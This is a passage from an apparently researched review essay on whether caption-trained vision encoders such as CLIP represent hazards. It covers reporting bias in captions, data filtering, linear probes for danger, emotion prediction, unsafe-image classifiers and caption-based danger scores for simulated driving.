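| Molmo training data | 2.2 (3.3) | 16.8 (28.8) | 3.2 (6.0) | 0.3 (2.9) |

By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. This is a raw count, but colour words usually describe something in the picture. They are also easier to learn from, because black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, while scenes described as "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

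Counting matters least for hazards. Temporal language bears on intent and on situational danger, since both concern what happens next. Spatial language covers what is near what, such as a handle and the edge of a stove. Negation covers what is missing, which is often the entire hazard on a building site. *Absence is Presence* (2026) presents a dataset whose captions describe only such absences, such as a man on scaffolding with no safety rope or helmet, or a damaged well cover with no barriers around it. Someone had to write these captions for the purpose, and the maxim of Quantity suggests why they rarely occur naturally.

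The estimates are rough. About 19 of the 100 counting matches from LAION were genuine, which gives a 95% range of roughly 11% to 27% and puts the true rate between 1.0% and 2.4% of captions. The short keyword lists also omit "near" and "next to", which matter more for a child and a stove than "left of" does, and "no" and "without", the natural words for a missing guard rail. Captions must therefore convey nearness and absence somewhat more often than these rates indicate. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, so an encoder does get examples, though they are a tiny part of what it is trained to match.

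### The missing count of hazards

There seems to be no published count of words for hazards, threats, injuries or risks in LAION, DataComp or a comparable corpus, and one cannot be derived from the rates above. The closest evidence is a search that Cai and colleagues ran on the captions of LAION-400M for the 146 concepts in their OpenCLIP test and for related expressions, although none of the 15 groups of concepts covers hazards. Captions mentioned the average colour 2.16% of the time and the average everyday object 1.63% of the time, but the average stereotype, such as "gangster look", only 0.0003% of the time. Mental states such as "nervous" and "focused", which are loosely related to intent, also tended to be rarer than objects.

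*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, its larger English-language successor. The classifier rated at most about 0.03% of the first set and 0.04% of the second as aggressive. But its makers trained it to detect misogyny and racism, so it would flag a caption that threatens immigrants but not one that mentions a frayed cable.

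Even a good count of hazard words would not answer the question. The share of captions that mention a hazard is

$$P(m)=P(h)\,P(m\mid h)+P(\bar h)\,P(m\mid \bar h)$$

where h means that the image shows the hazard, $\bar h$ that it doesn't, and m that the caption mentions it. What matters for training is mostly $P(m\mid h)$, the rate of mention when the hazard is there. Suppose that 0.02% of captions mention a cable lying across a walkway, and always truthfully. If 2% of images show such a cable, captions mention it one time in a hundred and training mostly teaches the encoder to ignore it. If only 0.02% of images show one, captions mention it every time and the hazard is merely rare. Cai and colleagues give the same warning about their own counts, which do not separate concepts that people omit from concepts that seldom appear.

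A keyword search would also miss many mentions of hazards because their wording varies so much. *TSHA* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, collected 12,720 descriptions of hazards from its annotations. After merging variants of the same words, it still had 12,487 different phrases, which it sorted into 64 types. A sounder method would be to have people mark the hazards in a random sample of web photographs and then check whether the captions mention them. If 1% of photographs showed a hazard, they would need to look at 10,000 to find about a hundred.

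### Harms that make news and hazards that don't

Captions probably mention newsworthy harms often and latent hazards almost never. When a car has crashed or a shop is on fire, that is the reason for the photograph, so a caption writer following the maxim of Relevance would mention it. A cable lying across a hallway is in the picture by accident, so the writer has less reason to mention it. No one has compared the two rates, so this difference is still a hypothesis.

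If this is right, an encoder trained on captions mostly learns what harm looks like after it has happened. The caption on a news photograph of a burnt kitchen describes the fire. A warning system needs to recognize the kitchen an hour earlier, when a cloth was too close to the burner, but the caption on any photograph taken then is about dinner.

Purpose-built datasets divide in a similar way, though they reflect what their makers looked for rather than what people post. *Image Captioning and Classification of Dangerous Situations* (2017) collected 1,008 images of events such as car accidents, fires, fights and injured people. Its makers found no existing captioned set of this kind and told their 20 annotators to write primarily about the accident or incident. TSHA, by contrast, includes cables across walkways and cluttered floors. An encoder that did well on the 2017 images could easily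 fail on TSHA's. Captions would be only one possible reason, because a burning car is also far easier to see than a loose cable.

### What filters remove

Before training, developers use automatic filters to remove many web images and captions, and the safety filters mainly target sexual content. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for building image–text datasets, drops any pair whose caption scores above 0.1 in any category of a toxicity classifier. Its image filter targets sexually explicit pictures, not violent ones. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a classifier that tags pornographic and sexualised images. *MONET* (2026), a dataset that draws on LAION, removes an image if any of three such classifiers flags it. Its safety filtering overall removed 2.1% of the images.

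Google's filters may remove violent images as well as sexual ones. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) used Google's SafeSearch tool to remove "harmful" images from WebLI-100B, a larger version of the dataset behind SigLIP. SafeSearch rates images for both kinds of content, but the paper does not specify which ratings led to removal.

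Safety filters probably keep some photographs of injuries and violence from reaching the encoder, but how many depends heavily on the filter. When *No Safe Dose* (2026) applied four safety classifiers to the same 7.94 million images, the strictest flagged 12.76% and the most lenient 1.21%. A photograph of an everyday hazard, such as a cable across a hallway, should pass all four. If newsworthy harms really are captioned better than other dangers, safety filters remove some of the best supervision on danger in web data.

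Quality filters remove far more. The usual method, CLIP-filtering, uses an existing CLIP model to score how similar each image is to its caption and discards pairs that score too low. LAION-400M required a similarity of at least 0.3, and DataComp's version keeps the top 30%. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs to see what it drops.

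Captions that mention gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms, and images from non-Western websites passed less often than Western ones. The keyword list did not include disability. Among about 11,000 images in which face-detection software found exactly one face, the software labelled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Images of older women passed less often than images of older men. Age is a cue to vulnerability, so this could leave an encoder with fewer examples of some of the people most easily hurt, although the software that assigned the age and gender labels makes mistakes.

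Photographs from popular American and British news sites passed more often than average, but those from the broader category of news and media sites passed less often. Stock photographs passed most often. They usually show tidy kitchens, for example, so favoring them may also make everyday hazards rarer in the data, though Hong and colleagues did not examine that.

CLIP-filtering could also make a blind spot permanent. If CLIP barely represents the direction of a pan handle, mentioning it in a caption adds little to the caption's similarity score, and may even lower the score by displacing words that CLIP represents better. The filter would then tend to discard the rare captions that could have helped train the next encoder to represent handle direction. Hong and colleagues suspect a similar effect for groups of people, with the filter partly recreating CLIP's own training data, but nobody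 has tested this for hazards.

### How frequency affects accuracy

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much rarity costs. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, mostly objects but also scenes and some activities, and counted the training pairs in which both the caption and the image contained each one. For the images they used a tagging model. Across ten CLIP models and four training sets, accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency f:

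$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of percentage points to a concept's score. If a concept with 1,000 examples scores 40% and one with 10,000 scores 50%, reaching 60% takes 100,000 examples and reaching 70% takes a million.

The pattern held after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets, and also in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions, so near-copies of test images in the training data do not fully explain it. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every training set, and mostly the same concepts were rare in each, so switching from one web corpus to another is unlikely to help. When they tested 40 CLIP models on the 290 rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, though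 the gap was smaller for larger models.

They also found that the caption and image shared none of the listed concepts in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of pairs in a set of Flickr photographs.

Later work extends the finding. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that frequency also predicts how well CLIP handles new combinations of objects. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same relationship between frequency and accuracy on LAION-400M, then showed the model rare concepts more often during training. The model's accuracy on those concepts exceeded that of a model that had seen twice as many samples, with almost no loss on common ones. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selected a subset of training images that favours rare concepts and links this to better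 recognition, measured partly with linear probes.

More data can help too. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion distinct image-text pairs, using the same training compute. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, but accuracy at guessing where a household photograph was taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. They credit this partly to cultural details too rare to learn from a smaller dataset. Filtering the data with CLIP reduced this cultural diversity.

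These results are fairly encouraging for kind-level danger, because a developer can add more pictures whose captions name a venomous snake. They are less encouraging for situational danger. "Within reach" has no fixed appearance, so a model learns less from each example than it does from a picture of a snake, and a developer cannot easily oversample examples that no caption or tagging model identifies.

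### Models tested on what captions omit

A model might still learn a skill from very few captions. Kamath and colleagues therefore adapted four existing benchmarks in which a model has to pick the right description of an image:

- The spatial test has 412 photographs of two household objects, with one on, under, left of or right of the other.
- The counting test has 507 images with between two and ten objects of a kind.
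- The negation test has 800 images, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not wooden", only one of which is true.
- The temporal test has 200 images, each with a choice between a caption that places it before an event and one that places it after.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models. OpenCLIP models match images with captions, and the others answer in text.

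| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 (2024) | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
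| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

Pairs of expert annotators got everything right. The closed models' scores are badly out of date, because the models are all from 2024 and their developers have replaced them several times since. Even in 2024, the best of them had nearly solved the spatial test, but negation was the clear weak point.

The OpenCLIP models score far below chance on negation because they ignore the word "not". Given an image of a wooden chair, they rate "not wooden" above the correct caption because it contains "wooden". Their accuracy on negation was close to 100% minus their accuracy at recognising the attributes themselves, so the image embeddings carried the attributes and the models failed at handling the text. Because the benchmarks test a whole model, a low score may come from a text encoder that cannot represent the question rather than from the image encoder.

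To find out whether scale would solve the problem, Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models that varied in size, training set (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs) and number of samples seen during training (3, 13 or 34 billion). Error falls steeply on ImageNet as models use more computing power, but it did not fall on the spatial and temporal tests. On negation it fell very slightly and stayed around 87%. Counting improved, but matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

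This fits with what Udandarao and colleagues found. A larger corpus contains more examples of rare things such as wormsnakes, but the people who write its captions are still just as unlikely to mention what is missing from an image. The contrast is less certain for temporal reasoning, because a test of 200 images has a 95% range of about seven points either way, so it could miss a modest improvement. Kamath and colleagues also note that such trends may not hold at much larger scales. The study covers only models that match images with captions. Molmo, trained on text with more examples of these skills, does far better with only seven billion parameters.

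Captions in other languages did not help either. An OpenCLIP model whose training data included captions translated into English scored lower than the original on three of the tests, and only 15.5% on negation. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things. That is plausible, but a single model is weak evidence for it. The largest drop was in counting, from 43.4% to 23.3%, and the counting images came from LAION's English-captioned data, which may have given the original model an advantage.

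### Asking for what captions leave out

If captions omit things because nobody asked about them, people should mention those things when asked. Kamath and colleagues gave online workers the same 100 COCO photographs with one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets: COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, which is part of Molmo's training data. Kamath and colleagues wrote the fourth, which asked for all four skills. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each skill.

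| Skill | New instructions | PixMo | LLaVA-1.5 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Temporal | 44 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting | 39 | 43 | 38 | 23 |
| Spatial | 14 | 21 | 17 | 8 |

The workers could evidently see what was missing and guess what would happen next, but they didn't mention either until asked. Since the photographs were the same throughout, this is good evidence that reporting bias caused the omissions.

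Requiring longer captions adds only some kinds of information. With COCO's instructions and a minimum of 50 words, 10 of 50 captions contained spatial information and 25 contained counts, about double the earlier rates, but none contained negation or temporal information. Asking for one kind of information also did little to increase the others. A developer who wants captions about danger would therefore probably have to ask about danger specifically. A general request for negation could yield "he is not wearing a hat" as easily as "there is no guard rail".

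Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a large dataset this way, so they ran a small experiment on counting. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, to match the rate their instructions had produced. Accuracy on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary training data, with 6.9% counting, raised it only to 50.7%. The 3.7-point difference is about 19 images out of 507, so chance could account for a good part of it. The counting examples also came from an existing question-answering dataset, not from captions written under the new instructions. The team ran no such experiment for negation or temporal reasoning, which matter more for hazards.

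### Machine-written captions

Many developers now have a model write captions or other training text for images. *Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (2023) predicts that these captions will have reporting bias, as human captions do, because language models learn from what people write. The LLaVA-1.5 data support this. GPT-4 wrote much of the text, under instructions to mention object counts and relative positions. Keywords for both appeared at a higher rate than in COCO, but Kamath and colleagues confirmed only about half of the counting matches when they checked them. GPT-4 often miscounted or put an object on the wrong side. Negation and temporal language, which the instructions didn't request, remained rare.

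Newer captioning models make fewer such errors, and they can follow a request to describe hazards. But a model cannot describe a hazard it fails to notice, and an encoder trained on its captions may miss that hazard too. Some models also refuse to process the images in which harm is most visible. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) asked models to rate the emotions that photographs evoke. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked pictures of accident victims, severe wounds and a bloodied child, while GPT-4.1 blocked only sexual images. Refusals during captioning would remove such pictures from the training data unless the developer had another source of captions.

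## Can dangerous kinds of things be recognised from a frozen encoder?

Linear probes on frozen embeddings can separate many dangerous kinds of things from harmless ones, including kinds absent from the probes' training data. This fits the theory of caption training, because captions often name what a picture shows, and kind-level danger follows from what a thing is. Encoders trained without captions also do fairly well. None of these tests measures situational danger.

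### Probes for "is dangerous"

The most direct evidence comes from Oneata and colleagues. They began with a published set of properties that volunteers had listed for common objects, such as "has four legs" and "is dangerous". The set had gaps because volunteers, like caption writers, leave out the obvious. They mentioned teeth for tigers but not for cats. Oneata and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o about every combination of 278 properties and 1,854 kinds of object, more than 515,000 questions. The number of kinds labelled dangerous rose from 121 to 299. For ten sample properties, GPT-4o confirmed 94–100% of the volunteers' answers. That check would reveal dangers GPT-4o missed, but not harmless things it wrongly called dangerous.

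Each probe's score is its F1 on kinds left out of its training, minus a guesser's F1. Across all 278 properties, SigLIP averaged 50.1, CLIP 48.4, Swin-V2 47.0 and DINOv2 44.5, compared with 15.4 for an untrained SigLIP. Swin-V2 and DINOv2 learned without captions, so pretraining itself matters far more here than captions do. SigLIP's small lead over DINOv2 may come from more training data rather than from captions, since SigLIP trained on about 4 billion images and DINOv2 on 142 million.

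The paper's appendix gives separate scores on four properties for four models. Two of the models, CLIP's text encoder and the language model Gemma, work from text. Gemma received only sentences about each object.

| Property | CLIP (images) | Swin-V2 (images) | CLIP (text) | Gemma (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous | 44.8 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 51.0 |
| Made of wood | 47.8 | 46.1 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
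| Tastes sweet | 72.9 | 72.9 | 59.8 | 71.8 |
| Has four legs | 76.6 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 75.7 |

Gemma scores six points higher than CLIP's image encoder on danger, but the two are within three points of each other on the other properties. CLIP's image encoder beats Swin-V2 by six points on danger and by less than two on any other property. Both gaps suggest that text helps a model learn which things are dangerous, although CLIP and Swin-V2 also differ in their design and training images.

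These scores are well above chance but too low for a dependable alarm. Since 299 of the 1,854 kinds are dangerous, guessing gives an F1 of about 0.16, which puts CLIP's raw F1 at about 0.61. If the probe missed as many dangerous kinds as it wrongly flagged safe ones, it would find about 182 of the 299 and raise about 117 false alarms. Some of these errors are debatable, because the right answer isn't always clear. Oneata and colleagues give the corkscrew as an example.

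They also tried to predict how strongly people associate 155 kinds of object with various experiences. Anger and disgust were relatively easy for most models to predict, but harm and benefit were surprisingly difficult. Harm seems harder to read from an embedding than anger, since the sample was equally small for both.

### What text records about danger

Researchers had found information about danger in word vectors some years earlier. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (Sommerauer and Fokkens, 2018) used Word2vec, a network that learned to represent each word as 300 numbers by predicting the words around it in news articles. A linear classifier trained to recognise dangerous things from these vectors reached an F1 of 0.86. A cruder method, which classified a word as dangerous if its vector lay close to the average vector of the dangerous words, reached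 0.61 and found mostly weapons and no animals.

The classifiers labelled the rhinoceros dangerous but not the giraffe or the zebra. They also recognised cocaine and hepatitis C as dangerous, although most of the dangerous words in the data were weapons or animals. A small neural network trained on the same vectors correctly labelled "imitation pistol" as not dangerous.

An F1 of 0.86 is only modestly better than the 0.76 a classifier would score by answering "dangerous" every time, because 131 of the 215 test words named dangerous things. Sommerauer and Fokkens also ran a version that counted a thing as harmless whenever volunteers had not listed danger among its properties. The linear classifier scored only 0.57 on that version, close to the 0.61 for CLIP's images.

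They conclude that text records things' effects on the world better than their appearance. Colours scored lower, with an F1 of 0.47 for yellow, but yellow things made up a much smaller share of their test, which also lowers F1. The difference is probably real but smaller than the gap in scores.

If a language model has learned from text which things are dangerous, the encoder only has to let it recognise a revolver, not mark the revolver as dangerous.

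### Reading the danger or the category

A probe for danger may work by recognising a few categories, such as guns and big cats. Oneata and colleagues measured how far this could explain their results. For each property, they calculated the share of its positive examples that fell into one broad category, then compared this with the probe's score. The correlation across properties was 0.59 for CLIP and 0.56 for SigLIP. It was 0.34 even for the untrained SigLIP, so broad categories differ to some extent in simple visual features like texture. No single category covers all dangerous things, but a probe could still succeed by combining several.

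Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, tested this with typical colour, a property they could remove from the picture. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object that have a typical colour, such as bananas, converted the photographs to grey and evened out the brightness. They trained probes to predict the typical colour and tested them on kinds of object left out of training. Probes on all five encoders scored between 40% and 44%, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour. DINOv2 scored highest, though the differences were small.

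To see where this information came from, they trained a second probe to name the object. In the later layers of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and Swin-V2, the predicted colour matched the typical colour of the predicted object about 55–65% of the time, even when the second probe named the wrong object. The probes therefore seem to get much, but not all, of their colour information from the object's identity.

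The danger of a kind of thing is similar in that a photograph of a cobra doesn't show its venom. But Chen and colleagues warn against extending their findings to properties such as function, and no edit can remove the danger from a picture of a cobra and leave the cobra, as greyscale does with colour. Whether a probe detects danger or only category matters most for unfamiliar things. A system that has learned only that guns, snakes and big cats are dangerous can warn about a rattlesnake, but it has no basis for judging a dangerous machine unlike any of them.

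### Feelings as a stand-in for threat

Photographs of dangerous things also tend to provoke strong feelings, so studies that predict viewers' feelings from images provide some indirect evidence. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, used 900 photographs that 822 people had rated for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (how calming or stirring). They ran the photographs through 180 vision models and fitted linear regressions to predict the average ratings from each layer's output, testing each regression on a photograph left out of the fitting.

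Average ratings contain some noise because people disagree. To allow for this, Conwell and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and $r_{\text{split}}$ is the agreement between halves after a correction for their smaller size, then the share of explainable variance that a model predicts is

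$$\frac{r^2}{r_{\text{split}}^2}$$

For arousal, the 72 models trained to recognise objects had an average r of 0.688, and $r_{\text{split}}$ was 0.963. The ratio of their squares is 0.473/0.927, or about 51%. For valence, the ratio was 45%. The deepest layers gave the best predictions, which suggests that the regressions relied on the content of a scene more than on its colours and textures.

Every trained model did better than an untrained copy of itself, but category labels made no difference. Averaged across ratings of arousal, valence and beauty, the correlation was 0.685 for object-recognition models and 0.688 for self-supervised models trained on the same images without labels.

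Models trained with captions did better still. The best CLIP model predicted 87% of the explainable variance, compared with 73% for the best model trained without captions, again with beauty included. CLIP also had far more training images, so Conwell and colleagues compared models of three sizes, all trained on the same 15 million images. Caption training beat self-supervised training by 4.1 percentage points in the small model and 4.6 in the large one, but the difference in the middle one was not significant. Combining the two methods worked best at every size. In the large model, the combination beat captions alone by 12 points, and OpenAI's CLIP beat the combination by another 12. Captions therefore seem to help a little, but the choice of images and adding self-supervised training can each matter more. Conwell and colleagues add that some captions may contain emotional words, such as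 "a beautiful sunset", which would directly supervise the model on these feelings.

Arousal is only a stand-in for threat, since sexual images can be as arousing as violent ones. Requiring low valence as well as high arousal excludes pleasant excitement, but still includes scenes that are merely disgusting or in which the harm is already over. Raters report what they feel, so a hazard they don't notice doesn't affect the rating, and a bottle of drain cleaner may leave them calm. Many threats involve a person as source or victim, but Conwell and colleagues' predictions were weakest for photographs of people, with an average correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.76 for landscapes.

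Arousal can be predictable even in scenes with almost no visible threat. Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, collected 1,544 photographs of places such as offices, cafés, shrines and derelict buildings, all without people. About 120 Japanese adults rated each photograph on each of two scales, valence and arousal. Linear regression on the summary vectors of a frozen CLIP predicted the ratings with an R² of 0.87 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. A vision transformer trained on category labels reached 0.78 and 0.75. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training on captions, because the two encoders learned from different images.

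Yonekura and colleagues also checked whether photographs with similar CLIP embeddings had similar ratings, using Moran's I, which is higher when neighbours are more alike. For arousal, it was 0.57 in their collection and 0.74 in the 900 photographs that Conwell and colleagues used. They speculate that the older set of 900 has clearer groups of arousing images, including violent, sexual and threatening scenes. If that is right, a regression for arousal partly detects those groups, and its accuracy does not measure how well it would detect threats alone.

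Fear is closer to threat than arousal is. When *Visual Affect Analysis* asked whole vision-language models to predict how people would rate photographs, the predictions had average correlations with human ratings of above 0.79 for fear but only 0.44 to 0.52 for arousal. The low figures for arousal need not conflict with the better results from frozen encoders, because the vision-language models answered without any training on ratings, whereas a regression fitted to hundreds of ratings can find information that a model does not use when it answers. Other researchers have built fear predictors by fine-tuning an encoder, but the encoder may have learned to recognise frightening scenes only during the fine-tuning.

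### Classifiers for violent and unsafe images

Developers already use frozen CLIP encoders to find unsafe images. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built a classifier called Q16 to help the makers of datasets find images that viewers might find offensive, threatening or upsetting. Q16 learns two vectors, $\mathbf{z}_+$ for acceptable images and $\mathbf{z}_-$ for inappropriate ones, and assigns each image to the vector that its embedding **f** resembles more. With all three vectors scaled to length one, it flags an image when

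$$(\mathbf{z}_- - \mathbf{z}_+)\cdot\mathbf{f} > 0$$

This is a linear probe without the constant term, so Q16's accuracy measures what a weighted sum can extract from CLIP's summary vector.

Schramowski and colleagues trained and tested it on photographs that people had rated from immoral to moral. For comparison, they trained ordinary linear probes on encoders pretrained on ImageNet's category labels. All the encoders in the table stayed frozen.

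| Encoder | Pretraining data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 78.4% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet, about 21,000 categories | 82.1% |
| ResNet50 | CLIP's 400 million captioned images | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP's 400 million captioned images | 94.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP's 400 million captioned images | 96.3% |

The three ResNet50 encoders have broadly the same design, so most of the difference between them probably comes from pretraining. CLIP's pretraining used captions and many more images, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. CLIP's vision transformers passed 90% with only 60 labelled photographs, which suggests that the distinction is prominent in their embeddings.

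The test was fairly easy, however. Of the 2,941 photographs in the full collection, Schramowski and colleagues used only the 962 that people rated clearly immoral and the 712 they rated clearly moral. They left out the 43% in between, where a classifier would make most of its mistakes. Immorality is also only another stand-in for danger. The collection's negative themes include inequality and discrimination as well as harm, and a rattlesnake on a path is dangerous without being immoral.

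Schramowski and colleagues then applied Q16 to ImageNet, where it flagged 40,501 of about 1.33 million images. The categories with the most flags were gas masks (797), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725), and it also flagged hundreds of ticks and spiders. A gas mask protects its wearer, so Q16 seems to respond to things that people associate with danger, whether or not they cause it. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per category, so Q16 missed nearly half the revolvers, although the researchers wanted it to catch everything potentially inappropriate.

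Q16 found more than types of object. The images it flagged included a bathtub stained with blood, burning buildings and people in a mountain-bike accident. The harm in all of these is visible because it has already begun. Schramowski and colleagues recommend that people review the flagged images, because Q16 may mostly reflect the moral views of the 2,716 people who rated the photographs.

Several other safety classifiers run on CLIP. *UnsafeBench* (2024) describes one that adds five linear classifiers to the encoder, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, trained on only 800 labelled images, all from image generators. The filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion compares an image's embedding with those of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude", and LAION's classifier also concentrates on sexual content. Even the classifiers that cover violence are designed to detect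 images that would disturb a viewer, and a photograph of a hazard such as a loose stair rail is not disturbing.

Test sets for these classifiers can also make the task too easy. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* describes one with 205 unsafe images, showing nudity, violence or firearms, and 237 safe images from a collection without people. A classifier could sort many of these correctly just by detecting people. Results also depend heavily on the alarm threshold. For the paper's own classifier, which uses a fine-tuned CLIP, a slightly higher threshold cut the reported false alarm rate from 16.5% to 3.6% but raised the miss rate from 6.8% to 23.1%. The accuracies in the same table do not fit these rates, so only the direction of the trade-off is reliable.

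### A knife in a block and a knife at the edge of a table

A screwdriver is labelled harmless in Sommerauer and Fokkens's data, but one of the images that Q16 flagged in ImageNet's screwdriver category showed a person murdered with one. Both judgements are reasonable, because the danger of a screwdriver depends mostly on what someone does with it. A single label for each kind of object cannot express this dependence on use, which is true of many household objects.

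Oneata and colleagues' probes could not have detected such differences, because averaging the photographs of each kind of object mixes knives in blocks with knives at the edges of tables. Q16 and the arousal regressions do work on single photographs, but their training images differ in many ways besides an object's position. For example, a model can easily separate a murder scene from a picnic without any information about where the knife is.

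Suppose two photographs of a kitchen differ only in the knife's position, and their embeddings are $\mathbf{f}_{\text{edge}}$ and $\mathbf{f}_{\text{block}}$. A probe with weights **w**, trained to recognise dangerous kinds of things, gives them scores that differ by

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{f}_{\text{edge}}-\mathbf{f}_{\text{block}})$$

The probe's training doesn't favour a positive difference, because both photographs show a knife. The difference could be zero, in which case the probe would warn about both kitchens or neither. It could be negative if a block full of knives looks more like a collection of weapons than a single knife on a table does. Even if the difference is zero, the encoder may still represent the knife's position, and a probe trained on matched pairs labelled by position might find different weights that separate the two photographs.

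## Do scores based on captions about danger detect hazards?

A linear probe for danger needs labelled images, but CLIP can score danger without them because it can compare an image with any sentence. A developer can write captions about crashing and about driving safely, measure how closely a camera frame matches each, and use the difference as a danger score. Several teams have trained simulated cars with such scores. In the most detailed test of one, the score changed before a crash, but apparently because the view stopped resembling the scene in the captions, not because the encoder detected the obstacle.

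### How captions become a score

Let **f** be the embedding of a frame and **t** the embedding of a caption, all scaled to length one. With a set P of safe captions and a set N of danger captions, the score is

$$m=s_+-s_-=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t\in P}\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{t}-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t\in N}\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{t}$$

Here $s_+$ is the frame's average similarity to the safe captions and $s_-$ is its average similarity to the danger captions. The score $m$ is often called the margin, and a low value is supposed to mean danger.

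The formula simplifies to m = **f**·**w**, where **w** is the average safe embedding minus the average danger embedding. The score is therefore a linear probe whose weights come from captions instead of labelled images. If the score fails to detect hazards, the encoder may still contain information about them, because a probe trained on frames from just before crashes could find better weights.

*VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) used half this difference to train a car in CARLA by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. Its example captions are "the road is clear with no car accidents" for safe and "two cars have collided with each other on the road" for danger. The encoder, a large OpenCLIP model, stayed frozen. The score sets the car's target speed, from a standstill at −0.03 or below to full speed at 0 or above, so tiny differences in similarity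 can change the target speed a great deal.

The trained cars completed 93% of their test routes, but the reward also depended on lane position, heading and stability, so this result doesn't establish what the score detects. In the same tests, cars trained with four earlier methods that relied on caption similarity alone averaged at most 0.53 km/h and completed no routes. Huang and colleagues also prove that maximising the score steers a car towards safe states, but they assume that the embeddings accurately represent what is in the frame.

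Other methods vary the captions. LORD uses only danger captions, while VLM-RM measures how far a frame has moved from "a car" towards "a car is driving safely". *DriveMind* (2025) warns that because VLM-RM has no danger caption, it may reward unsafe scenes that partly match the safe one. Two newer systems try to work around the limits of fixed captions. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the contrast between safe and danger captions but argues that this contrast cannot capture a pedestrian's path or intent, so it adds a larger vision-language model that examines several frames whenever a detector finds a safety-critical object. *Found-RL* (Qu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares frames with captions about driving actions instead of danger, and chooses the captions according to the car's speed and route to reduce what it calls CLIP's "dynamic blindness".

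### What happens to the score before a crash

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, tested the score with three trained policies (the programs that choose a car's actions) that never received it, so it could not influence their driving. The policies drove 180 episodes of 1,000 steps each in FormulaOne, a simulated racetrack with barriers. A frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 compared each frame with four safe captions, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and four danger captions, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

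They converted the margin into a confidence between 0 and 1, as the system under test does:

$$\kappa=\left|\frac{2}{1+e^{-100m}}-1\right|$$

If a frame has an average similarity of 0.27 to the safe captions and 0.25 to the danger captions, m is 0.02 and κ is 0.76. Swapping the two similarities also gives a κ of 0.76, because κ measures how far apart they are, not which is higher. The safe captions matched better in 99% of frames from the driver's viewpoint, so a low κ nearly always meant a small positive margin. An alarm that went off whenever the danger captions matched better would almost never have gone off.

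The cars made 130 isolated contacts, each after at least 20 steps without one. Tetteh and Fleming compared κ at 15, 10 and 5 steps before each contact with κ at contact-free moments in the same episode. κ began to fall about 20 steps before contact, then levelled off at a lower value. It fell by 0.16 on average. A fall from 0.76 to 0.60, for example, would mean the margin shrank from 0.020 to about 0.014.

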